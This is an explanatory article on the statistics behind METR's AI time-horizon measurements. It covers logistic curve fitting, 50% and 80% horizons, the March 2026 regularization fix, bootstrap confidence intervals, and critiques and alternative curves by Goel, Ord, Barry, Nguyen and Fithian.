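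The square root is a compromise between those two extremes. It acknowledges that 16 related tasks say more about an agent than one task does, but less than 16 unrelated ones. The exact rule has little effect on METR's real data, where dropping the weights altogether changes horizons by less than 10%. (With weights, the quantity that METR maximises is no longer strictly the probability of the results, but the search works in the same way.)

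### When failures raise the 80% horizon

If the invented agent failed all ten of its 256-minute attempts instead of passing two, and everything else stayed the same, the best-fitting slope would rise from 0.57 to 0.82.

| Task length | First results | First fit | Changed results | Second fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 9 of 10 | 89% | 9 of 10 | 93% |
| 16 minutes | 7 of 10 | 73% | 7 of 10 | 73% |
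| 64 minutes | 5 of 10 | 46% | 5 of 10 | 35% |
| 256 minutes | 2 of 10 | 22% | 0 of 10 | 9% |
| 50% horizon | | 53 minutes | | 37 minutes |
| 80% horizon | | 10 minutes | | 11 minutes |

The agent did worse on some tasks and no better on any. Its 50% horizon fell by almost a third, but its 80% horizon rose slightly.

This happens because a logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so one end can't change without changing the other. The new failures lower the right side of the curve, which makes it steeper and therefore higher on the left. The two curves in the table cross at about 16 minutes, where both have a success rate of 73%. The 50% horizon is to the right of the crossing, where the new curve is lower, and the 80% horizon is to the left, where the new curve is higher.

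Failures on easy tasks have the opposite effect. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, by pretending that it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record.

The reason is that maximum likelihood penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. Suppose an agent passes nine out of ten attempts at some very easy tasks. A curve with a 99.9% success rate there makes this result about forty times less probable than a curve with a 90% success rate. The fitted curve is therefore flatter and falls to 50% at a longer task length. For an agent with a horizon in the middle of the suite's range, results on longer tasks would limit this effect. But TH1.1 has no tasks of more than 30 hours, so there is little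 data beyond Opus 4.6's horizon to limit it. Among the agents that METR checked, only Opus 4.6 had a substantially shorter 50% horizon after the change.

The horizon drops from 12 hours to 9 if the agent succeeds on a few tasks of under 15 minutes that it had failed, so the 12-hour figure is hard to defend as a precise measurement. Failures on such short tasks have no obvious connection with how an agent handles a full day's work.

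### From the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Putting this into the equation gives:

1.386 = *β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Dividing by *β* puts the 80% horizon 1.386/*β* doublings below the 50% horizon, which is *h*·2^(−1.386/*β*) in minutes or hours. With the invented agent's first slope of 0.57, the gap is 2.43 doublings, a factor of 5.4. Dividing 53 minutes by 5.4 gives an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes.

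When METR publishes both the 50% and 80% horizons for an agent, the formula can be reversed to find the slope, which is 1.386 divided by the number of doublings between them. METR's early figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, were 59 and 15 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes.

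| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Doublings between them | Slope (by arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.98 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 3.42 | 0.41 |

These slopes are calculated from rounded horizons, and METR did not publish them. They mean that Opus 4.5's success rate falls much more gradually as tasks get longer. Its curve predicts a 53% success rate on a four-hour task, compared with 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

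The two curves cross at about 7 minutes, and below that the older agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has the higher fitted success rate. On one-minute tasks, the fitted failure rate is 3.5% for Opus 4.5 and 1.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon differs little from those of older models, and The Decoder concludes from this that the model "mainly shines on longer tasks". That may be partly true, but a slope is weak evidence for it, because a few careless failures on easy tasks can flatten the whole curve.

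METR also has more direct evidence that differences in slope are mostly noise. Fitting the same slope to every agent predicted an agent's results on unseen task families better than fitting separate slopes did. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison and found the same. METR's figures imply that a common slope would shorten Opus 4.6's longer horizon from about 12 hours to roughly 8 hours 20 minutes, and lengthen its shorter one from about 70 minutes to roughly 1 hour 35 minutes.

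A common slope would also make every agent's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon. Publishing both would then add nothing to a comparison between agents. The fit could not show that an agent was unusually reliable or unreliable for its 50% horizon, even if it was.

### Why reliability is hard to measure

The curve gives a horizon for any success rate, not only 50% and 80%. For 95%, the odds are 19 to 1 and the gap from the 50% horizon is 2.944/*β* doublings. For 99%, the odds are 99 to 1 and the gap is 4.595/*β* doublings. The estimates quickly become unreliable at these high success rates.

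The next table returns to the invented agent's two sets of results. Its last two columns use simple calculations with the agent's first slope to show how many independent tasks METR would need near each horizon to locate it with the same precision, and how much the horizon would shrink if 2% of tasks were broken and impossible to pass.

| Success rate | Horizon, first results | Horizon, no successes at 256 minutes | Tasks needed, relative to 50% | Shrinkage if 2% of tasks are broken |
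|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53 minutes | 37 minutes | 1 | 5% |
| 80% | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 1.6 | 12% |
| 95% | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 5 | 46% |
| 99% | 12 seconds | 45 seconds | 25 | 100% |

Two extra failures on four-hour tasks double the agent's 95% horizon and almost quadruple its 99% horizon. Nobody tested this agent on tasks shorter than four minutes, so both horizons depend entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

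More data would help, but the fourth column shows how much METR would need. A logistic curve is steepest at 50%, where doubling the task length changes this agent's success rate by about 14 percentage points. At 99%, a doubling changes it by only about half a point, so METR would have to measure the success rate extremely precisely to tell whether the 99% horizon was 10 or 20 seconds. Luck causes smaller swings in the success rate at 99% than at 50%, but this only partly makes up for the flatter curve.

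The necessary tasks would also be hard to make. METR explains on its public page of current horizons that they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time reliably. The formula gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 99% horizon of about 38 seconds, which falls in the gap between the SWAA and HCAST tasks. It gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of 7 seconds, which would make it far less capable than its predecessor. It is much more likely that the curve doesn't hold this far from 50%.

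Kwa and colleagues therefore stopped at an 80% success rate, and wrote that they had too little data to measure horizons at very high success rates, such as 95%, with confidence.

### The dispute over 50%

METR's choice of the 50% horizon as its headline figure makes good statistical sense. This horizon needs the fewest tasks to estimate, is least sensitive to broken tasks, and is one of the two numbers that the fit estimates directly. The other is the slope. The 80% horizon depends on both numbers, so errors in either affect it.

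None of this shows that 50% is a useful level of performance. *The latest AI scaling graph*, an early critique by Marcus, praises how carefully METR built its tasks but argues that the whole graph rests on a flawed premise. Marcus finds it odd to rate a problem's difficulty by how long an expert takes, and to rate an AI system by the problems it gets right half the time. One of his examples is a program that matches payments across currencies and time zones without processing any of them twice, which took METR's experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes to write. A 50% chance of getting a working program would do little to reassure a company that needed one.

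The choice of success rate can greatly affect how much improvement is measured. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, from 59 to 289 minutes, while the 80% horizon grew only 1.8-fold, from 15 to 27 minutes. The headline 50% figure therefore overstates the improvement for anyone who needs work done correctly four times out of five.

The 80% horizon is the less trustworthy of the two measures, which weakens the support that comparison seems to give Marcus. METR estimated in a March 2026 note that fitting other reasonable curves could raise recent agents' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the recorded task lengths probably push the 80% horizon down further. If an hour-long task is recorded as taking 15 minutes, an agent's failure on it counts as a failure on a 15-minute task. The true gap between the two horizons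 is therefore probably smaller than the published one, though METR's checks don't show that it disappears.

The 50% level is best understood as the most convenient success rate at which to compare agents. A time horizon at a higher success rate would be a poor replacement as the headline figure, because the available tasks don't allow nearly as good an estimate of it.

### The mistake METR corrected in March 2026

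On 3 March 2026 METR changed its published horizons because it had found a mistake in the fit. Until then, its software hadn't looked for the most likely curve alone. It had also subtracted a penalty for steep slopes, and had maximised:

10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − *β*²

Statisticians call such a penalty regularization, and it can help when data are scarce. If an agent passes every task shorter than an hour and fails every longer one, for example, the likelihood keeps rising as the curve gets steeper, and only a penalty keeps the fitted slope finite. METR's agents, however, had mixed results on many tasks, and METR concluded that there was no good reason to pull their slopes towards zero.

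The penalty made every curve slightly too flat, which lengthened the estimated horizons of strong agents and shortened those of weak ones. METR didn't penalise the overall height of the curve, so the average fitted success rate still had to match the agent's actual average. The penalty therefore tilted the curve around the middle of the data. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong agent's horizon, so its curve tilted around a point above 50%, and the flatter curve fell to 50% at a longer task length. A weak agent's curve tilted around a point below 50%, so the flatter curve crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

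The table shows the effect on two invented agents if the penalty flattens their slopes from 0.50 to 0.45. At either slope, the strong agent passes 70% of two-hour tasks and the weak one passes 30% of 15-minute tasks.

| Agent | 50% horizon, correct slope | 50% horizon, too flat | 80% horizon, correct slope | 80% horizon, too flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 6.5 hours | 7.4 hours | 57 minutes | 52 minutes |
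| Weak | 4.6 minutes | 4.1 minutes | 41 seconds | 29 seconds |

Correcting the strong agent's slope shortens its 50% horizon by 12%. The real correction similarly cut recent agents' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier agents. The 80% horizons generally rose, and they changed most for earlier agents.

Both Claude pairs above predate the correction, so their slopes are somewhat too low. But this probably doesn't explain most of the unusual flatness of Opus 4.5's curve. METR's corrected figures for Opus 4.6 still imply a slope of about 0.41, although they come from the newer suite. Failures on easy tasks and errors in task lengths would flatten a curve even without a penalty.

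Kwa and colleagues had varied the penalty's strength in 2025 and found that it hardly affected the growth trend. That check was reasonable then, because the best agents' horizons were under two hours and the suite had plenty of longer tasks. By early 2026, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and the suite had few tasks longer than that to correct a curve that was too flat. A 20% cut is still about a third of a doubling, well inside the confidence intervals for such agents. METR left the penalty in its software for convenience but changed the 10 in the formula to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

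## Finding how uncertain a horizon is

An agent's measured horizon depends on which tasks are used, because some tasks suit a particular agent better than others of the same length. TH1.1 has 228 of the many software tasks that METR could have chosen. METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon to show how much the choice of tasks could change it.

METR can't build thousands of new suites to find how uncertain a horizon is, so it uses the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that makes new suites by drawing at random from the existing one. The method assumes that drawing from the suite is much like drawing from all the tasks METR might have chosen.

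### Resampling the suite

METR does the following for each agent separately:

1. Draw task families at random, as many as the suite contains, putting each one back after drawing it. Some families come up two or three times and others not at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, draw the agent's runs in the same way.
4. Recalculate the family weights, fit a logistic curve to the resulting suite and record the horizon.
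5. Repeat many times, sort the horizons and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The two ends of what remains are the ends of the interval.

Kwa and colleagues repeated the process 10,000 times. A typical draw from the 79 families of TH1.1 leaves out about 29. If the agent did badly on those 29, its horizon for that draw will be longer than the published one.

Resampling only the runs would be simpler but would make the intervals far too narrow. Suppose an agent makes eight runs at each of 20 one-hour tasks, which form ten families of two. The agent passes every run in five families and fails every run in the other five, so its success rate is 50%. The last column of the table converts success rates into horizons, assuming a slope of 0.57.

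| What is resampled | Middle 95% of success rates | Middle 95% of horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Runs only | 50% to 50% | 1 hour to 1 hour |
| Tasks, ignoring families | 30% to 70% | 21 minutes to 2 hours 48 minutes |
| Families, then tasks, then runs | 20% to 80% | 11 minutes to 5 hours 24 minutes |

Resampling the runs doesn't change the estimated horizon, because every run of a task had the same result. The agent appears to have a horizon of exactly one hour, even though ten other families could easily have led to an estimate of half an hour or two hours. Running each task a hundred times wouldn't help.

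Real agents are slightly less consistent. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so resampling its runs would not change the results on the others. The choice of tasks matters much more. In its March 2026 note, METR calls it the main source of uncertainty and estimates that this uncertainty is often a factor of two in each direction.

When METR moved to TH1.1, it found that the new horizons generally fell within the old intervals. This was a weak test of the intervals, because 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite, some of them revised.

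### When an agent passes nearly everything

To estimate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it passes. The strongest agents fail so few tasks that the data barely constrain the right-hand side of their curve.

Suppose an agent passes 90% of one-hour tasks and attempts ten 16-hour tasks. With only two task lengths, the logistic curve goes exactly through both success rates, so the horizon is easy to calculate.

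| 16-hour tasks passed | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7.4 hours |
| 4 of 10 | 10 hours |
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 30 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 91 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 1,830 hours |
| 9 of 10 | none, because the curve is flat |

With three passes instead of five, the horizon is about half as long, and with seven it is almost six times as long. The bootstrap produces both kinds of result, so the upper end of the interval is far from the estimate while the lower end is fairly close to it.

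This happened with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon has an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate is 2.4 times the lower end, and the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. The upper end is also more than twice the length of the suite's longest tasks, so it depends on extending the assumed curve well past the data. Lee quotes METR's David Rein stressing that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

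Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, came even closer to the limit. METR tested an early version and gave its horizon only as "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the result to its public page in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Mythos Preview has a longer estimated horizon than Opus 4.6, but the upper end of its interval is lower, so neither upper end should be taken as a realistic limit on what the agent can do.

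Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, which is too few to measure success at that length precisely, whatever statistical method is used. Suppose an agent can do exactly half of all tasks of that length. If five such tasks are picked at random, it will pass four or five of them almost one time in five, and one or none just as often.

Marcus objected to claims that Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's graph, arguing that the suite can still measure much longer horizons at an 80% success rate. He is right that 80% horizons are further from the suite's limit, since even Opus 4.6's was only about 70 minutes. But the 80% horizon can't simply replace the 50% horizon when the suite runs out of long tasks, because it is less trustworthy.

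Longer tasks, like those in TH2, make it possible to measure longer horizons, but timing people on them is expensive. Two successful attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human work METR timed for the original suite.

### How much a few tasks can matter

Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon also depended heavily on a few results. Thirty-four of the TH1.1 tasks are public, and METR recalculated each agent's horizon without them. Most agents' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

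Nearly all of the drop came from the RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had passed 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs. Opus 4.6 passed 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR thinks the successes are probably genuine, since the model is especially good at making programs faster or more accurate. But a suite with fewer tasks of this kind would have given the model a much shorter horizon. The published interval allows for this, as 7 hours is well inside it.

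### Goel's critique

Goel (2025) had raised a similar problem in *How to game the METR plot*, a widely discussed post from December 2025. The best agents' horizons had passed through the range from one to four hours that year, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Goel argued that 14 tasks were far too few to support the forecasts, research priorities and comparisons between companies that people were basing on the chart.

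A rough calculation shows how much a few tasks could matter in that range. From one hour to four is two doublings, so 14 tasks means seven per doubling. Passing two more of them would therefore lengthen a horizon by about two sevenths of a doubling, or 22%, and passing five more would lengthen it by 64%. (This ignores the family weights and the influence of tasks outside the range.)

Goel also pointed out that the topics of these tasks are public. Most are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, so a company could lengthen its agent's horizon by training on similar ones. It could do this unintentionally, because AI companies already want to improve these skills. The bootstrap wouldn't reveal this, since the extra training would raise the agent's results in every resample and shift the whole interval upwards.

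Goel's post reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, give or take 15 percentage points, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The agent failed every task between two and four hours long, and those failures lowered the whole fitted curve. Between 30 minutes and two hours, the curve ran below the 95% confidence intervals for the agent's actual success rates.

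Only six tasks were in the two-to-four-hour range, and most were cybersecurity contests. Goel guesses that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking skills because they can be dangerous. Kwa and colleagues report that the same agent completed some tasks longer than four hours, which suggests that something other than length made the six tasks so difficult. If they had been on other topics, the agent's horizon might have been well over an hour.

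Goel's last argument is that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. Goel calculated horizons using only each agent's overall score and assuming a slope of 0.7 for every agent, and these horizons grew exponentially, much like METR's. Goel concluded that the horizon may add little to an ordinary benchmark score.

### Refits without the logistic curve

A METR employee, replying to Goel's post in a personal capacity, replaced the logistic curve with a straight line relating success rate to the logarithm of task length. The line fit some agents' results so poorly that the error bars became huge, but the horizons still grew exponentially.

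The employee gave a simpler explanation for the trend. The suite's task lengths are spread roughly evenly across doublings, and agents' overall scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. Each doubling of the horizon therefore requires about the same gain in score, whichever curve METR uses. This also explains why Goel could recover the trend from scores alone. The trend wasn't guaranteed, though, because scores could have stopped rising. As another commenter noted, an agent that passes one more task continues the trend only if it is released at the right time.

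Another refit assumed no overall shape. For each task length (1 minute, 2 minutes, 3 minutes and so on), a commenter estimated the agent's success rate using only tasks of similar length. The commenter then formed an interval from all the lengths at which the true rate could plausibly be 50%, and used the middle of that interval as the agent's horizon. The intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, because results on much shorter or longer tasks no longer helped to locate the horizon, but the trend was similar. After seeing the refits, Goel leaned towards thinking that the logistic form didn't matter.

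Goel had also suspected that success rates fall steadily with task length only because of the very short SWAA tasks. A commenter removed those tasks and found almost the same decline, 7.6 percentage points per doubling of task length instead of 7.2. Without them, task length explained about half of the variation in success, down from roughly four fifths. A METR researcher replied that this is expected, because task length always explains less of the variation when the tasks differ less in length.

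These replies address the shape of the curve but not the objection about the 14 tasks, because every refit used the same ones. One author of METR's 2025 paper agreed in the thread that the limited number and range of tasks is among the main reasons to be cautious about the measure. Other commenters defended it by citing six years of steady growth, and one answered that this is little evidence about the most recent year, which is the period people most want to know about.

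Goel's critique is therefore strong against individual horizons and short-term changes, but much weaker against the long trend. The horizon doubled about 13 times between GPT-2 (2 seconds) and Opus 4.5 (4 hours 49 minutes), and the 14 tasks cover only two of those doublings. Opus 4.5 shows how misleading a single result can be. Its horizon put it about four and a half months ahead of the trend, but a commenter who compared its success rates at each task length by eye thought it was only one or two months ahead.

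### Errors that agents share

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the intervals are too wide to separate even agents that obviously differ. In its example, the intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, even though the newer model is clearly more capable.

METR may be able to tell two agents apart even when their intervals overlap, because most of the width comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both agents in the same direction. If the suite contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, every agent near that level gets a longer horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that agents tend to pass and fail the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between their results. They conclude that errors in horizons are highly correlated too, so they trust the growth trend more than any one agent's horizon.

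Suppose two agents each have an interval that runs from half their horizon to double it. The intervals overlap unless one horizon is at least four times as long as the other. If the two errors were independent, a ratio of 2.7 would be enough to show a difference at the usual 95% level, and if they had a correlation of 0.75, a ratio of 1.6 would be enough. Readers can't work out the correlation from METR's published intervals, because METR resamples each agent separately.

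The same errors in the human times also affect every agent's horizon, because METR uses the same task lengths for all agents. These errors are large, since METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, though averaging several attempts reduces the error. An error that stretched every task length by the same factor would leave the ratios between agents' horizons unchanged.

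Random errors in task lengths don't cancel as fully. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose lengths METR overestimated, and only the strongest agents pass many of these. METR estimated the effect by adding more random error to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to zero error. This calculation lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes but hardly changes the horizons of agents before Opus 4.5. METR considers the result very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

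The published intervals leave out error in the human times. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis, also treats those times as exact and warns that this makes its intervals too narrow.

Shared errors therefore matter most when someone wants to know what a horizon means in hours, or compares agents with very different horizons. GPT-4's 4-minute horizon and Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon depend on largely different tasks, so an error in one may not affect the other. When two agents have similar horizons, errors that affect only one of them matter more. These include luck in the agent's runs, which the bootstrap accounts for, and a poorly suited scaffold, cheating, and training on the suite's topics, which it does not.

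### Comparing two published horizons

The following steps help to judge whether two agents' horizons really differ:

1. Check that both figures come from the same suite, the same version of the fit and the same rule for cheated runs. Any of these can change a horizon by more than the gap between two good agents.
2. Check whether either horizon is near the suite's ceiling, which for TH1.1 is 16 hours. Treat a figure above it as a lower bound. The results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, for example, can't show how much longer the newer agent's horizon is.
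3. Look at the intervals. If they don't overlap, the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the gap. If they do overlap, the published figures alone don't settle the question.
4. For overlapping intervals, use METR's public code and data to resample both agents together. Draw the same families and tasks for both, divide one horizon by the other, and repeat. If the middle 95% of the ratios are all above 1 or all below it, the choice of tasks probably doesn't explain the gap.
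5. Look for causes that affect only one agent, and see whether the gap survives without the few tasks that contribute most to it. Opus 4.6's horizon was about twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which put it roughly six hours ahead. Without the public tasks, the lead would shrink to little more than one hour, assuming that GPT-5.2's horizon changed as little as most agents' did.

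## Testing whether the logistic curve has the right shape

A bootstrap interval shows how much a horizon depends on the choice of tasks, but not how much it depends on the logistic curve, because METR fits a logistic curve to every resample. The curve comes from educational testing, not from an account of why agents fail, and several other falling curves also fit the results closely.

### A constant rate of failure

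Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a curve based on an explanation of why agents fail at longer tasks. Ord asks why an agent that can do an 8-hour task can't do a 16-hour one, since the longer task might be just two shorter ones in a row. He suggests that a long task is a chain of steps, that failing one step fails the whole task, and that the risk of failure is the same for every minute the task would take a human. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would then have only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

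Under this rule, success falls with task length the way a radioactive sample decays with time, and the 50% horizon *h* is the agent's half-life:

*p*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

On Ord's curve, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. METR's curve has two adjustable numbers for each agent and Ord's has only one, so his would be more informative if both fitted equally well. Ord drew his curve over METR's charts for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well overall, better for some agents and worse for others. He didn't compare the two curves formally and described his results as merely suggestive.

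Because the curve has only one adjustable number, the 50% horizon determines all the others. Setting *p*(*t*) equal to a success rate *q* and taking logarithms gives:

*t* = *h* · log₂(1/*q*)

Since log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The same calculation for 99% gives 0.0145, or about one seventieth. At the time, METR estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. Ord calculated that at that pace agents would reach any given task length at 99% success about four years after reaching it at 50%.

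*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, offers an explanation that doesn't treat a task as a chain of steps. The Bradley–Terry model, which underlies chess ratings, gives each player a strength and sets the odds of winning equal to the ratio of the two strengths. If an agent's strength is its horizon *h* and a task's strength is its length *t*, the agent's odds of success are *h* to *t*. This is METR's logistic curve with the slope fixed at 0.69, so the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon.

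| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, constant failure rate | 80% horizon, Bradley–Terry | 80% horizon, METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 72 minutes | 27 minutes |

Both ideas work for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where Ord considered the gap between 19 and 15 minutes to be within the margin of error, but neither works for Opus 4.5. METR's old penalty on steep slopes can't be the main reason, because the gap is just as large for Opus 4.6 after the correction. A constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, but METR's figure is about 70 minutes.

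METR calculates its 80% horizons from a fitted logistic curve, so the table compares one curve with another, not with raw results. A few failures on easy tasks can make the logistic estimate too short. But METR estimates that other reasonable curves would at most double recent agents' 80% horizons. Doubling Opus 4.5's would give 54 minutes, still far short of 93 minutes.

### Failure rates that fall as tasks get longer

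If these figures are roughly right, agents fail short tasks more often than a constant failure rate predicts. They must then fail long tasks less often than it predicts, because both success curves have to pass through 50% at the same task length. The failure rate per minute of human work would decrease as tasks get longer.

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data that allowed the rate to change. It used the Weibull curve, a standard description of how long machine parts last, which adds a second number, *k*:

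*p*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original curve. When *k* is below 1, each further minute adds less risk of failure than the minute before. Every agent had a *k* below 1, and most were near 0.6. Newer agents didn't have a clearly lower *k* than older ones, so the newer agents had improved by failing less at every task length rather than by changing the shape of their curve.

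The table compares three curves for an invented agent with a one-hour horizon. The Weibull curve has a *k* of 0.6, and the logistic curve has a slope of 0.57, which makes the two about equally steep at one hour.

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Weibull | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 76% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 24% |
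| 16 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 9% |

Between 15 minutes and 4 hours, the Weibull and logistic curves differ by at most about four percentage points, and METR would need a very large number of tasks to tell them apart in that range. The relative differences are much larger at the ends. The Weibull curve predicts almost twice as many failures on one-minute tasks, and its 99% horizon is 3 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for the logistic curve. On METR's data, Ord estimates that the two 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. The logistic curve fits slightly better overall, but Ord slightly favours the Weibull as a more plausible description of an agent working on a task. The data support only his more cautious conclusion, that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

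A falling failure rate could mean that agents become more reliable as they work, but it can also appear if some tasks are easier than others of the same length, as Ord pointed out in a footnote in 2025. METR's published results don't show directly which is happening, because they contain the length of each task and whether the agent passed, but not the point at which it went wrong.

An agent's failure rate can be constant on every task and still appear to fall with task length when the tasks are combined. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 3 hours on half of all tasks and 20 minutes on the other half. It passes 79% of the easier one-hour tasks and 12.5% of the harder ones, or 46% overall. If the combined failure rate were constant, the agent would pass 46% squared, or 21%, of two-hour tasks. It actually passes 32%, because it still passes 63% of the easier ones.

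METR's baseliners show the same pattern more strongly, with a *k* of about 0.37. Their success rate was 50% on 1.5-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would then predict about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded on more than 20%. This may be because people recover from mistakes better than agents do. But the group also mixed stronger and weaker engineers, which slows the decline just as mixing tasks does. The curves therefore can't show how well either people or agents recover.

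### Eleven other curves

Alexander Barry tested eleven alternatives to the standard fit in the March 2026 note for METR. They included the Weibull curve and a logistic curve that levels off at a 99.5% success rate. The limit is based on research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 attempts. Other alternatives had no fixed formula, such as a rolling average of the success rate on tasks of similar length.

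A flexible curve will always fit the data it was drawn through, so Barry compared the curves on results they hadn't been fitted to. He removed one agent's results on one task family, fitted each curve to the remaining data and predicted the missing results. He repeated this for every agent and family. Removing single tasks would have been too easy a test, because the results on similar tasks in the same family would have made the missing ones easy to predict.

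He scored the predictions by squared error and by logarithmic score. The squared error of an 80% prediction is 0.04 if the agent succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more heavily. If the agent fails, the logarithmic score rises from 1.6 for an 80% prediction to 6.9 for a 99.9% prediction, while the squared error rises only from 0.64 to almost 1.

The logistic curve with one slope for all agents did best on both scores. Barry had begun by moving the agents' slopes part of the way towards their average, and the predictions kept improving the further he moved them, up to the limit where all agents share one slope. This suggests that separate slopes reflect more noise than real difference between agents. The Weibull curve, most of the other logistic versions and one of the curves without a formula scored close together behind it, so the test gives little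 reason to prefer one shape to another.

Barry also gave each agent its own monotone spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces that can bend in many places but can't switch between rising and falling. These splines didn't beat the common slope either. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because the bends in each spline had to be estimated from one agent's results alone.

The choice of method affected Opus 4.6 most. Reasonable methods gave it 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2. Most other agents' horizons varied less. Dropping the very short SWAA tasks changed horizons by less than 10%.

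Correcting for random errors in the human times removes much of the disagreement about Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. The table uses the correction that lowered the agent's standard horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. The uncorrected figures for the last two curves are calculated from METR's percentages.

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 50% horizon, corrected | 80% horizon | 80% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
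| Logistic, own slope | 12 hours | 7 hours 38 minutes | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Logistic, common slope | 8 hours 20 minutes | 7 hours 51 minutes | 95 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | about 11 hours | 7 hours 4 minutes | about 77 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Weibull | about 11 hours | 6 hours 49 minutes | about 68 minutes | 74 minutes |

The corrected 50% horizons are all within about an hour of each other. The common-slope figure hardly changes, probably because agents with horizons well inside the suite's range help set the slope, while Opus 4.6's own slope depends on a few long tasks with doubtful lengths. About 8 hours is therefore a better estimate for this agent than the published 12. But Barry warns against relying on the exact figures. When he added about as much error as he thinks the lengths already contain, the horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes more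 than doubled.

### One flexible curve for every agent

Barry's common slope still makes difficulty rise by the same amount with every doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian kept the common slope but dropped that assumption. They used the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and the results of 26 agents, and wrote the log-odds of success as:

ln(*p*/(1−*p*)) = *α* − *β* · *f*(log₂ *t*)

Here *α* is an agent's ability, *β* is the common slope, and *f* converts human time into AI difficulty. In METR's method *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a monotone spline, which never falls but can bend at four points. All 26 agents share the same *f*, so each bend is estimated from every agent's results, and one agent's bad luck on a few tasks can't create it.

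They also fitted a fuller version in which each task has its own difficulty. A task's difficulty is the value of *f* for its length, plus one amount for its family and another for the task itself. Two ten-minute tasks can therefore differ in difficulty, and the typical difference between tasks of the same length can change with that length. As in ordinary item response theory, each task's difficulty is learned from the data, but human time still helps to predict it.

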